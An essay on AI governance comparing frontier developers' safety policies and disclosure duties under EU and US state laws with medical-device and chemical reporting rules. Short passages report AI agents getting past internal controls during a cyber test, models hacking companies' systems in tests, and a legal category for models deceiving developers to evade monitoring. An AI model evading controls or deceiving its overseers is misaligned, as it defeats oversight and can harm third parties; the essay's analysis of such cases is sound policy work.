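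Some governments can do more than this objection assumes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has evaluated frontier AI systems since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety. Such a body can test a developer's safeguards and compare them with those of other companies. The objection is stronger when a government has no such testers. It is also stronger for manipulation, because it is less obvious what an official should do with the news than it is for a software flaw or a pathogen.

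Of these four costs, only leaks give a strong reason to withhold a report on a mitigated risk, and that reason applies mainly to the technical details. Overload and commercial harm are better reasons to keep reports short, confidential and infrequent than to withhold them. If a government has no staff who can act on a report, that is a reason to hire some.

### How other industries treat a fix

Under US medical device rules, fixing a dangerous product triggers a duty to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The current text of Part 806, *Reports of corrections and removals* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires manufacturers and importers to report any correction or removal that they began in order to reduce a risk to health. They must report within ten working days of starting the work. The report must describe what went wrong, what the company has done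 and still expects to do, and any injuries.

The FDA's *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* (1997) explains the reasons for requiring these reports. Congress had been concerned that companies were correcting or removing products without telling the agency, or not telling it in time. This prevented officials from judging what a Senate report called "the adequacy of corrective actions". Some commenters on the proposed rule questioned the agency's authority to use one company's report to decide whether similar products from other manufacturers needed the same correction. The FDA answered that doing so was appropriate and necessary. Two of the arguments for disclosing mitigated AI risks are similar, namely that the company may have misjudged its fix and that its competitors may have the same problem.

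Manufacturers also asked to be exempt from reporting a correction if they later found that the device had never been dangerous. The FDA agreed only if the company reached that conclusion within the ten working days allowed for reporting. Otherwise, it wrote, "if the action has been completed, it should have been reported." A low probability of serious harm doesn't remove the duty to report either, because the definition of a risk to health in eCFR's *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* includes cases in which that probability is "remote".

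A separate rule requires manufacturers to report faster when an event calls for a fix. Under the eCFR's section on five-day reports, they have five working days to report an event that requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. In 1997, the ordinary deadline for reporting deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions was 30 days.

The FDA also had to deal with overload and commercial harm. Several of the 33 comments it received called the proposal too broad, and others raised concerns about trade secrets. The agency narrowed its definition of a risk to health and let companies keep records of less serious corrections instead of reporting them. It exempted routine servicing and corrections already reported under certain other rules. It also allowed companies to state that a report is not an admission that the device caused a death or serious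 injury. An AI rule could borrow most of this, including the record-keeping, which would let an agency look back at minor fixes if one later proved important.

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among countries, apply a similar principle to disease. Under Article 6, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern. The country must also report any health measures it has taken in response, such as quarantine or vaccination, which do not replace the notice. The phrase "may constitute" sets a low standard of proof, closer to "cannot rule out" than to "has reached". Local control of an outbreak can still affect whether a country has to notify, because the assessment depends partly on how likely the disease is to spread abroad and whether the country needs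 outside help.

Under section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that makes, processes or distributes an industrial chemical must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The section has no exception for a company that has since made the chemical safer to handle, and its only stated exception is for a company that actually knows the EPA has already been adequately informed.

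The word "presents" leaves some room for argument, as does Google's "poses". A company might argue that a chemical no longer presents a substantial risk if workers handle it only in sealed equipment. The EPA's long-standing guidance considers both how serious an effect is and how likely it is to occur, but for effects such as cancer and birth defects it gives relatively little weight to how many people are exposed. By analogy, an AI developer could argue that its mitigations made a moderate risk not reportable, but this would be harder to argue for a risk of mass casualties.

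Several exceptions in the device and chemical rules depend on whether the authority already has the information. For example, the FDA does not require a Part 806 report on a recall it ordered, because it already knows about the recall. On the residual reading of Google's word "unmitigated", by contrast, the company would not have to disclose a problem that has been solved, even if no official ever knew about it.

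These comparisons are weaker for models that nobody outside the company has used. Part 806 covers devices on the market and exempts "stock recoveries", which are corrections to devices that the manufacturer has not yet marketed or that have not left its direct control. A developer that adds safeguards before release could say that it has done the equivalent, and here the device rules support the residual reading. However, an unreleased model can cause harm in ways that a faulty pacemaker in a warehouse cannot, because somebody can steal the model and copy it without limit, and staff may already be using it for sensitive work. The parallel is closer after release, because a developer that patches a serious jailbreak is correcting a product already in use.

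The case for disclosing a mitigated risk is stronger for AI models than for medical devices, because repairing a device usually removes the fault, while a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous ability. But a report about a model's safeguards could also help a criminal much more than a report about a faulty pacemaker would.

The FDA can also act on what it learns. According to FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, manufacturers usually recall products voluntarily, but the agency can order a recall in the rare cases where a company fails to act. Google's clause gives the recipient of a report no power over the model. Even an official with that power could not recall stolen or published weights, so a warning that arrives after the safeguards have failed is less useful for AI than for a pacemaker.

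## What companies have promised, and how firmly

Device manufacturers report to the FDA because federal regulations require it, but Google's disclosure clause is part of a policy that Google wrote for itself. The clause's strength depends on its wording and on how easily Google can change it.

The verb in a promise shows how firmly the company has committed itself. "Will" states an obligation, "aim to" an intention, and "may" only a permission. A promise is also firmer if it has a deadline and if people outside the company can tell whether the condition that triggers it has been met. It should specify the minimum contents of a report, because otherwise a one-line message would satisfy it. Exceptions weaken a promise, especially if the company decides when they apply. Even a well-drafted promise gives little assurance if the company can delete it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

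One weak element in a promise can cancel a strong one. For example, a company that says it "will" notify officials "where appropriate" has promised hardly more than one that says it "may" notify them.

### Google's clause

Google "aims" to share information with governments, so it could share none and still keep its word. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* omits this qualification, saying that Google "will share information with government authorities". Google chose a softer verb for disclosure than for much of its internal procedure, where it uses "will". For instance, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company "will assess" how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL).

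Google also decides whether each condition is met: whether the model has reached a CCL, whether the risk is unmitigated, whether it is material to public safety, and whether sharing would help. Conditions that are each easy to meet can be hard to meet together. As an invented example, suppose that a model has reached a CCL and that Google would decide each of the other three questions in favour of disclosure 90% of the time. If the decisions were independent, Google would inform the government only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The same people would probably make all three decisions, however, so the figure could be closer to 90%.

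The last of these conditions, that sharing "will facilitate safety of frontier AI", is the hardest for an outsider to check. It is sensible in that a company should not have to send sensitive test results to an agency that cannot use or protect them. But Google has to predict what officials would do with information they have not yet seen, and officials know more about that than Google does. Read strictly, the condition could also exclude some of the most useful warnings, because the clause starts from a risk to the public but requires that disclosure make AI safer, which is narrower. For example, a report that led a health agency to buy more diagnostic tests would protect the public without making any AI model safer.

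The clause has no deadline, and because the information only "may include" the items on its list, none of them is compulsory.

Google reviews the whole framework at least once a year. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review any new version, but nobody outside the company has to agree to the changes. Google also writes that it will continue to "evolve" its disclosure process. It published version 3.1 without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

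### Anthropic's promise to notify

Anthropic once made a much firmer promise. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, the company wrote that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) standard, then the default for all its models.

The condition still depended on Anthropic's own assessment, but the policy limited the company's discretion. If its testers could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had passed it. Doubt therefore made notice more likely, whereas under Google's "has reached" wording it makes notice less likely. The condition did not require Anthropic to find that the risk was unmitigated, or that telling the government would help. The clause also covered unreleased models. According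 to a footnote, Anthropic would "likely" share evaluation details for those models with the government instead of publishing a summary.

The clause also set no deadline and did not specify what the notice had to contain or which agency should receive it. Anthropic could have complied by sending a short email to any relevant federal office months after the finding.

The condition soon mattered, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 later that month. The policy's glossary described ASL-3 as the safeguards required when a model "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". By that definition, Opus 4 required ASL-3 safeguards, so a notice was due. Anthropic could have argued that it had adopted ASL-3 as a precaution, and that a model does not "require" protections it may not need. The policy left such questions of interpretation to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee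 in charge of carrying it out. The policy did not oblige Anthropic to announce any notice it gave.

### How the clause disappeared

The clause on notice to government is missing from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 24 February 2026. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog. The changelog entry for 3.0 calls the new version "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate explanation, but does not mention the notice clause. Anthropic's online version history (2026) has marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, so readers had to compare the two texts themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a careful review by Williams and Freund of GovAI, covers the changes to thresholds, security and pausing but does not mention the removal of the notice clause.

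Anthropic has since amended the policy four times without restoring the clause, which is still absent from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It therefore moved its most demanding safety measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet them alone.

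This may justify dropping a promise to pause, but it is a poor reason to drop a promise to notify, because notifying a federal agency takes a few hours of staff time and does not let a competitor get ahead.

A better explanation is that, after Opus 4, each notice would have largely repeated the last. The rewritten policy also stopped using safety levels to define what future models would need, so the old trigger no longer fitted. But Anthropic could have attached the promise to one of its new thresholds. It may also have expected the law to require these notices, since it now handles legal requirements in separate documents.

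### What Anthropic offers instead

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the evidence on what the models can do, the mitigations in place, the remaining risk, and the company's reasons for believing that the benefits justify that risk. The reports cover all publicly released models and some that only Anthropic's staff use. If the company removes anything from the public version, it must say so.

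This promise is stronger than the old one in several respects. It uses the word "will", sets a schedule and specifies what the reports must contain. Anyone, including officials, can check whether a report has appeared and read it. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite, but came to see the Risk Reports as a valuable gain in transparency, particularly on internal models.

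However, officials may hear later. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish a risk analysis of the new model. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In version 3.4, this second duty covers only risks from automated AI research and from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The corresponding duty in version 3.0 also covered chemical and biological weapons.

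Suppose Anthropic finds in March that an unreleased model is much better than its predecessors at helping novices make a known biological weapon, and releases the model in June. The finding itself would have called for a notice under version 2.2, but under version 3.4 Anthropic may not have to report it to anyone outside the company until June.

The closest remaining equivalent concerns new chemical and biological weapons. If models can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop such weapons, Anthropic has promised to identify the most worrying ways this could happen, draft recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share both with policymakers. That would help officials prepare, but the promise has no deadline, and Anthropic could keep it without telling them which model had the ability or how it had performed in tests.

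The policy also provides for external review. Outside organisations with no financial interest in Anthropic receive a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their opinion of it, including whether they agree with what the company removed. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The review is a real check, but it is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable once it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which roughly means that Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised this definition in versions 3.1 and 3.4, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

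Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic consults the Trust on changes to the policy, but the Trust is outside the company's management, so these powers make the promise less dependent on Anthropic's executives. Williams and Freund object that the company is still "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

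### Other companies' wording

Of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, only Google now has a clause in its safety policy about telling a government that a model has reached a threshold. Companies tend to use firmer language about their own safeguards, but they still leave the decisive judgement to themselves. The table shows what seven developers say they will do once a model reaches a threshold. The Google and Anthropic rows are based on their 2026 policies, and the other rows are based on the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

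| Developer | Undertaking | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Google | to release the model only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk | how much risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic | to "maintain or improve on" existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons | whether new measures are as robust as the old |
| OpenAI | not to deploy a model at its High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | what is sufficient |
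| Meta | "will stop development" at the critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk | whether mitigation is possible |
| Microsoft | to rate the risk from low to critical and use the rating in decisions on release | the rating, which is qualitative |
| Amazon | "will apply appropriate safeguards" | which safeguards are appropriate |
| xAI | to set out thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" | whether to use them |

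Meta's commitment has the firmest wording and the most drastic consequence, but it applies only if Meta concludes that it cannot mitigate the risk, and a company with a product to sell has a strong incentive to conclude that it can. xAI relies more on numerical thresholds than most of the others. An outsider could in principle check whether a model has reached such a threshold, but this is less useful if xAI only "may" apply it. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying that they offer "important flexibility" while the science of risk assessment is young.

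### How the policies score

METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve of the policies it compared. A more demanding test, also from December 2025, produced much worse results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gave a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

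Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. The gap between the median and this hypothetical company's score was widest in risk governance, the part of the assessment that includes transparency, at 20% against 75%.

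The study assesses written policies, and a company may act better or worse than its policy. OpenAI's early announcement about Astra, for example, went beyond its framework. The scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark is severe because nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their rules. The reason for the low marks is therefore more informative than the ranking. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

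They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and warned that without changelogs, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible changes from backsliding. Anthropic removed its notice clause about two months later, so its score of 34% applies to the older policy.

### Is flexible wording justified?

Developers have a serious argument for flexible wording. Google bases its framework on "early and evolving research" and expects it to change substantially. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, gives the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing in a personal capacity. He argues that a binding commitment depends on predictions about the future, and that a company whose predictions are wrong has to spend its effort on the wrong things.

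One of Karnofsky's examples is Anthropic's promise to reach ASL-3 security, which led the company to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems. He thinks these limits were a reasonable choice, but he worries that the company neglected many smaller, duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. He adds that when a rule seems unreasonable to the staff who must carry it out, they may follow its letter and ignore its purpose.

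His other example concerns thresholds. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that assumed a clear line between safe and dangerous models would not have fit this case.

Karnofsky thinks even loose policies can be useful. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks that seek help with weapons better than they would have without the company's policy, because everyone there knew that leadership had publicly set this goal. In his view, a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public target, even if nothing forces it to meet it.

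Critics reply that a promise with no checkable condition cannot be broken. If Google never told any government about any model, nobody outside the company could show that it had violated its clause, because it might have concluded each time that sharing would not help. Public embarrassment cannot enforce the promise either if outsiders cannot see the failure.

Flexible promises can also mislead people about how firm they are. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for people thinking it had bound itself to pause, though the policy always allowed for revision. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. Williams and Freund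 share the worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat but not its new reports, but they still prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a commitment it would not keep.

Karnofsky wants people to judge each policy change on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is dishonourable. That is fair, but people can only judge changes they know about, and Anthropic did not mention this one in its changelog.

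His argument is also much weaker for promises to notify than for promises about safeguards. His examples concern expensive safeguards, which a company had to specify before it knew what would work. Notifying costs little and requires far less foresight. The state of the science may explain why Google cannot say exactly which test score amounts to a CCL, but not why the clause has no deadline.

Google could keep its current thresholds and add a clause such as "Within ten working days of assessing that a model has reached a CCL, or that we cannot rule this out, we will send our evaluation results and mitigation plans to a named agency. If we withhold anything, we will tell the agency what kind of information it is and why." Google would still decide whether a model had reached the threshold, so it could avoid reporting by deciding that it had not. But once Google found that a model had reached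 the threshold, or that it could not rule this out, an auditor with access to its records could use two dates and one document to check whether it had kept the promise. If the finding proved mistaken, Google would have to send a correction, which is much less of a burden than an unnecessary pause.

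## What the law already requires

Besides their voluntary promises, frontier developers have legal duties to report under laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. Unlike Google's clause, these laws set deadlines, name recipients and impose fines. But none of them requires a company to notify the authorities simply because it has found that a model can help someone make a weapon. The duties depend on how much computation went into the model, on its release, on certain incidents, or on a calendar date.

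### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the revoked US order, so chips that would take 58 days to reach the US threshold would pass the EU's in under six.

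The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the criterion or the day the company learns that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, sets the same deadline. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the notice can come before training ends because companies plan training and allocate computing power well in advance.

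The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the criterion. A company may argue in the same notice that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model to the systemic-risk category if nobody has notified the Commission about it. A company must give notice even if its model has safeguards. But officials learn mainly that a large model exists, and little about its capabilities involving pathogens.

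The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, learns much more from the Model Report. Developers submit this report under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Under the safety chapter published in July 2025, a signatory gives the office the report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report covers the model's evaluations, its mitigations and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It must include risks the company has already mitigated and explain how the company did so. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

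However, the Model Report comes late as a warning. It is due when the model is released, and a signatory may deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office accepts that the signatory is acting in good faith. A health agency that wanted to stock diagnostic tests before the public could use the model would have no time to do so.

The third duty concerns serious incidents, which developers must report to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Code sets deadlines that run from the moment a company learns of its model's involvement:

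- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential material, although the act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The higher figure applies, so a company with annual sales of €100 billion could face a fine of €3 billion.

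The main gap is in the act's scope. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the EU market. A developer that intends to sell its model in Europe will normally still have to send the compute notice during training, but one that keeps a model for its own researchers has a good argument that it doesn't have to tell the Commission anything.

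### How far EU enforcement has got

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, have a model taken off the market and impose fines. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the evaluation unit, which affects what officials can do with a report.

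On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties, including those on incidents. Mätzler had found the Commission very cooperative until then, and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

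The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents of 2026. According to a press report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices, which officials apparently did not already know. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai. OpenAI did not necessarily break the rules, because a lawyer could dispute whether the intrusion was a "serious incident". But despite the legal duty to report incidents, European politicians first heard of this one from a blog post rather than an official report from the company.

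Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, because a company could otherwise avoid the whole system by understating its training compute, at least until it was found out.

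### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and California's is the model for the other two. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and says they are in effect a national standard, since developers will operate in all three states.

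All three cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A model below that figure is exempt no matter how dangerous it is. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update this definition. Many of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

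A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

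The first three apply only after someone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that could design pathogens, the theft would become a critical safety incident only if it led to a death or injury. A signatory of the EU's Code would have to report a serious theft of that kind within five days.

Only the fourth kind of incident can come before any harm. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face intrusion falls into this category. OpenAI's agents got past internal controls during a test of cyber skills, which was not obviously a test designed to elicit deception. A lawyer could argue that California's reporting duty applied, or that it did not because bypassing a control is not the same as deceiving the developer. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI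 filed one.

These narrow definitions fit poorly with the reasons legislators gave. The California Legislature wrote that incident reports would help government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has a similar passage. But neither law requires an incident report when a capability emerges.

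California's incident reporting form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York's form requires the same information. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes the first three items in the reporting duty itself. In all three states, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

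| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
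| Schedule of internal-use summaries | every three months, or as the developer specifies | every three months, or as the developer and the office agree | every three months, or as the developer specifies, subject to the agency's agreement |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First annual report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

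New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, but lowered them in an amendment described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original fines would have been small compared with the EU's. In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and only large developers are liable for them, although smaller developers must also report incidents.

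### Summaries of internal risks

The duty closest to a threshold notice, which is less well known, requires a large developer to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. In California, developers submit the summary through the same secure portal as the incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

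Under this duty, a company must summarise any assessment it has made of a danger, even if the assessment found the risk negligible or the company has mitigated the danger. Google's word "unmitigated" leaves unclear whether mitigated dangers are covered.

None of the laws sets minimum contents for a summary, so they don't guarantee how much officials will learn. The words "resulting from internal use" also considerably narrow what a summary must cover. The definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's development, storage, use and deployment separately, so a company could classify theft of the weights as a risk of storage and misuse by customers as a risk of deployment. A biological capability would then appear in the summary only if the company had considered, for example, misuse by an employee. On a broader reading, a model's dangerous abilities always bear on the risk of using it. California's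 regulators could encourage that reading in guidance, but the text does not require it.

New York has more authority to fix this. Its office can refuse a reporting schedule it considers too slow, and may consider further reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. That power could plausibly support a rule that developers report each time a model reaches a capability threshold.

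State records laws keep both incident reports and internal-use summaries from the public. CalMatters (2025) noted that California legislators and the governor may receive incident reports, though their copies may be redacted. New York's office may pass both kinds of report to other government bodies. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to forward incident reports, including to the federal government, but the provisions do not mention the summaries. California also restricts the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". It is unclear whether the emergency office could send a federal biodefence agency a summary describing a model with alarming virology capabilities.

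By the time a model goes on sale, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer may redact the report for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but must normally describe what it removed and why.

### Company promises that become binding

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so California can fine a company for breaking commitments it wrote itself. If Google's policy is its framework under this law, the disclosure clause has legal force. To enforce it, however, the Attorney General would have to show that Google did not "aim" to share information, which would be very hard. A promise like Anthropic's old one, that it "will notify" a government entity, would be much easier to enforce. The law therefore gives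 companies a reason to use weaker wording in their commitments.

A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule was in force when Anthropic dropped its notice clause without recording the change. However, it may not have covered the policy that contained the clause, because Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents.

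Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, is more hopeful. It describes SB 53 as an attempt to gather evidence when legislating either too early or too late is risky. On this view, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, while government bodies check what the companies say.

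The text of SB 53 supports the critics. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California still has to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, among other things. One of the contributors to their report has since joined the office that receives the incident reports. The first official count of incidents is due in January 2027 and will be anonymised and aggregated.

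Illinois goes further by requiring each large developer, from 2028, to pay for a yearly audit by an outside body with no financial interest in the developer, and to publish the report with redactions. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors confirm whether companies meet their own standards, so a company with weak standards could pass easily. The audit covers the section of the law that requires internal-use summaries, so the auditors will check whether the company sent them. They need not directly check incident reports, which are in a different section.

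### One case under each law

Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to sell it in Europe and the United States. On 10 February 2027, when staff are already using the model, testers find that it has crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. An internal body accepts new safeguards on 9 March, and the model goes on sale on 3 May. Nobody has stolen the model or been harmed, and it has not deceived its developer.

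| Duty | When it falls due | What officials learn about the finding |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute notice | during training, before the finding | nothing |
| EU Model Report, under the Code | 3 May, day 82 | test results, safeguards, and why the company accepts the remaining risk |
| EU serious-incident report | never | nothing |
| Incident report in California, New York or Illinois | never | nothing |
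| Internal-use summary in the same three states | 31 March, day 49, if the company reports by calendar quarter | a summary, if the company counts the finding as a risk of internal use |
| Public transparency report in California or New York | 3 May, day 82 | a summary of the assessment and its results |

State officials receive the earliest notice seven weeks after the finding and three weeks after the repair. That notice may be very short, and it depends on a favourable reading of "internal use". If the company decided never to release the model, the state summaries might be the only reports to mention the finding.

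The month of work on safeguards does not affect any of these dates. If the company had left the model unprotected until late April, no report would have been due sooner. Google's clause at least starts from the right event. On the discovery reading, Google would aim to tell the government in February. Even on the residual reading, the clause could apply to a risk that had gone unmitigated for two months.

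### Events and calendars

The incident duties and the regular duties differ mainly in how they treat safeguards that work. Regular reports cover these safeguards as well as those that fail, but a developer that prevents all harm will rarely have an incident to report, however dangerous its underlying model. An incident rule therefore has much the same effect as the residual reading of "unmitigated", because officials hear mainly about failures.

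Regular reports are slower than incident reports when something goes wrong. If a finding is equally likely on any day of a three-month period, officials will wait about six and a half weeks for it on average, and 13 weeks at worst. Both waits would double if a developer in California chose to report every six months and persuaded officials that this was reasonable. New York requires incident reports within three days.

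A developer's silence is easier to interpret when reports are regular. Officials can ask for a quarterly summary that doesn't arrive, but when no incident report arrives, they may not be able to tell whether nothing has happened or the company has kept quiet. A developer that must report regularly still decides how much to write, so the report can become a form that a junior lawyer copies from the previous quarter.

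The two designs work best together, and all four jurisdictions use both in some form. However, none of the four makes a threshold finding itself trigger a report. If a rule had required companies to report new threshold findings within ten working days, officials would have learned of the case above in February.

### The federal gap

The United States briefly required AI developers to report such findings to the federal government. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect ongoing reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, the results of safety tests, and the measures they had taken in response to those results. The safety tests included tests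 of whether a model could help with biological weapons.

The order's definition of a dangerous model included models whose developers had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting the danger, so the company in the example would have had to report both the finding and the fix. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

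Nothing comparable has replaced it. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026) found no broad US requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. It followed OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face and Anthropic's report that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

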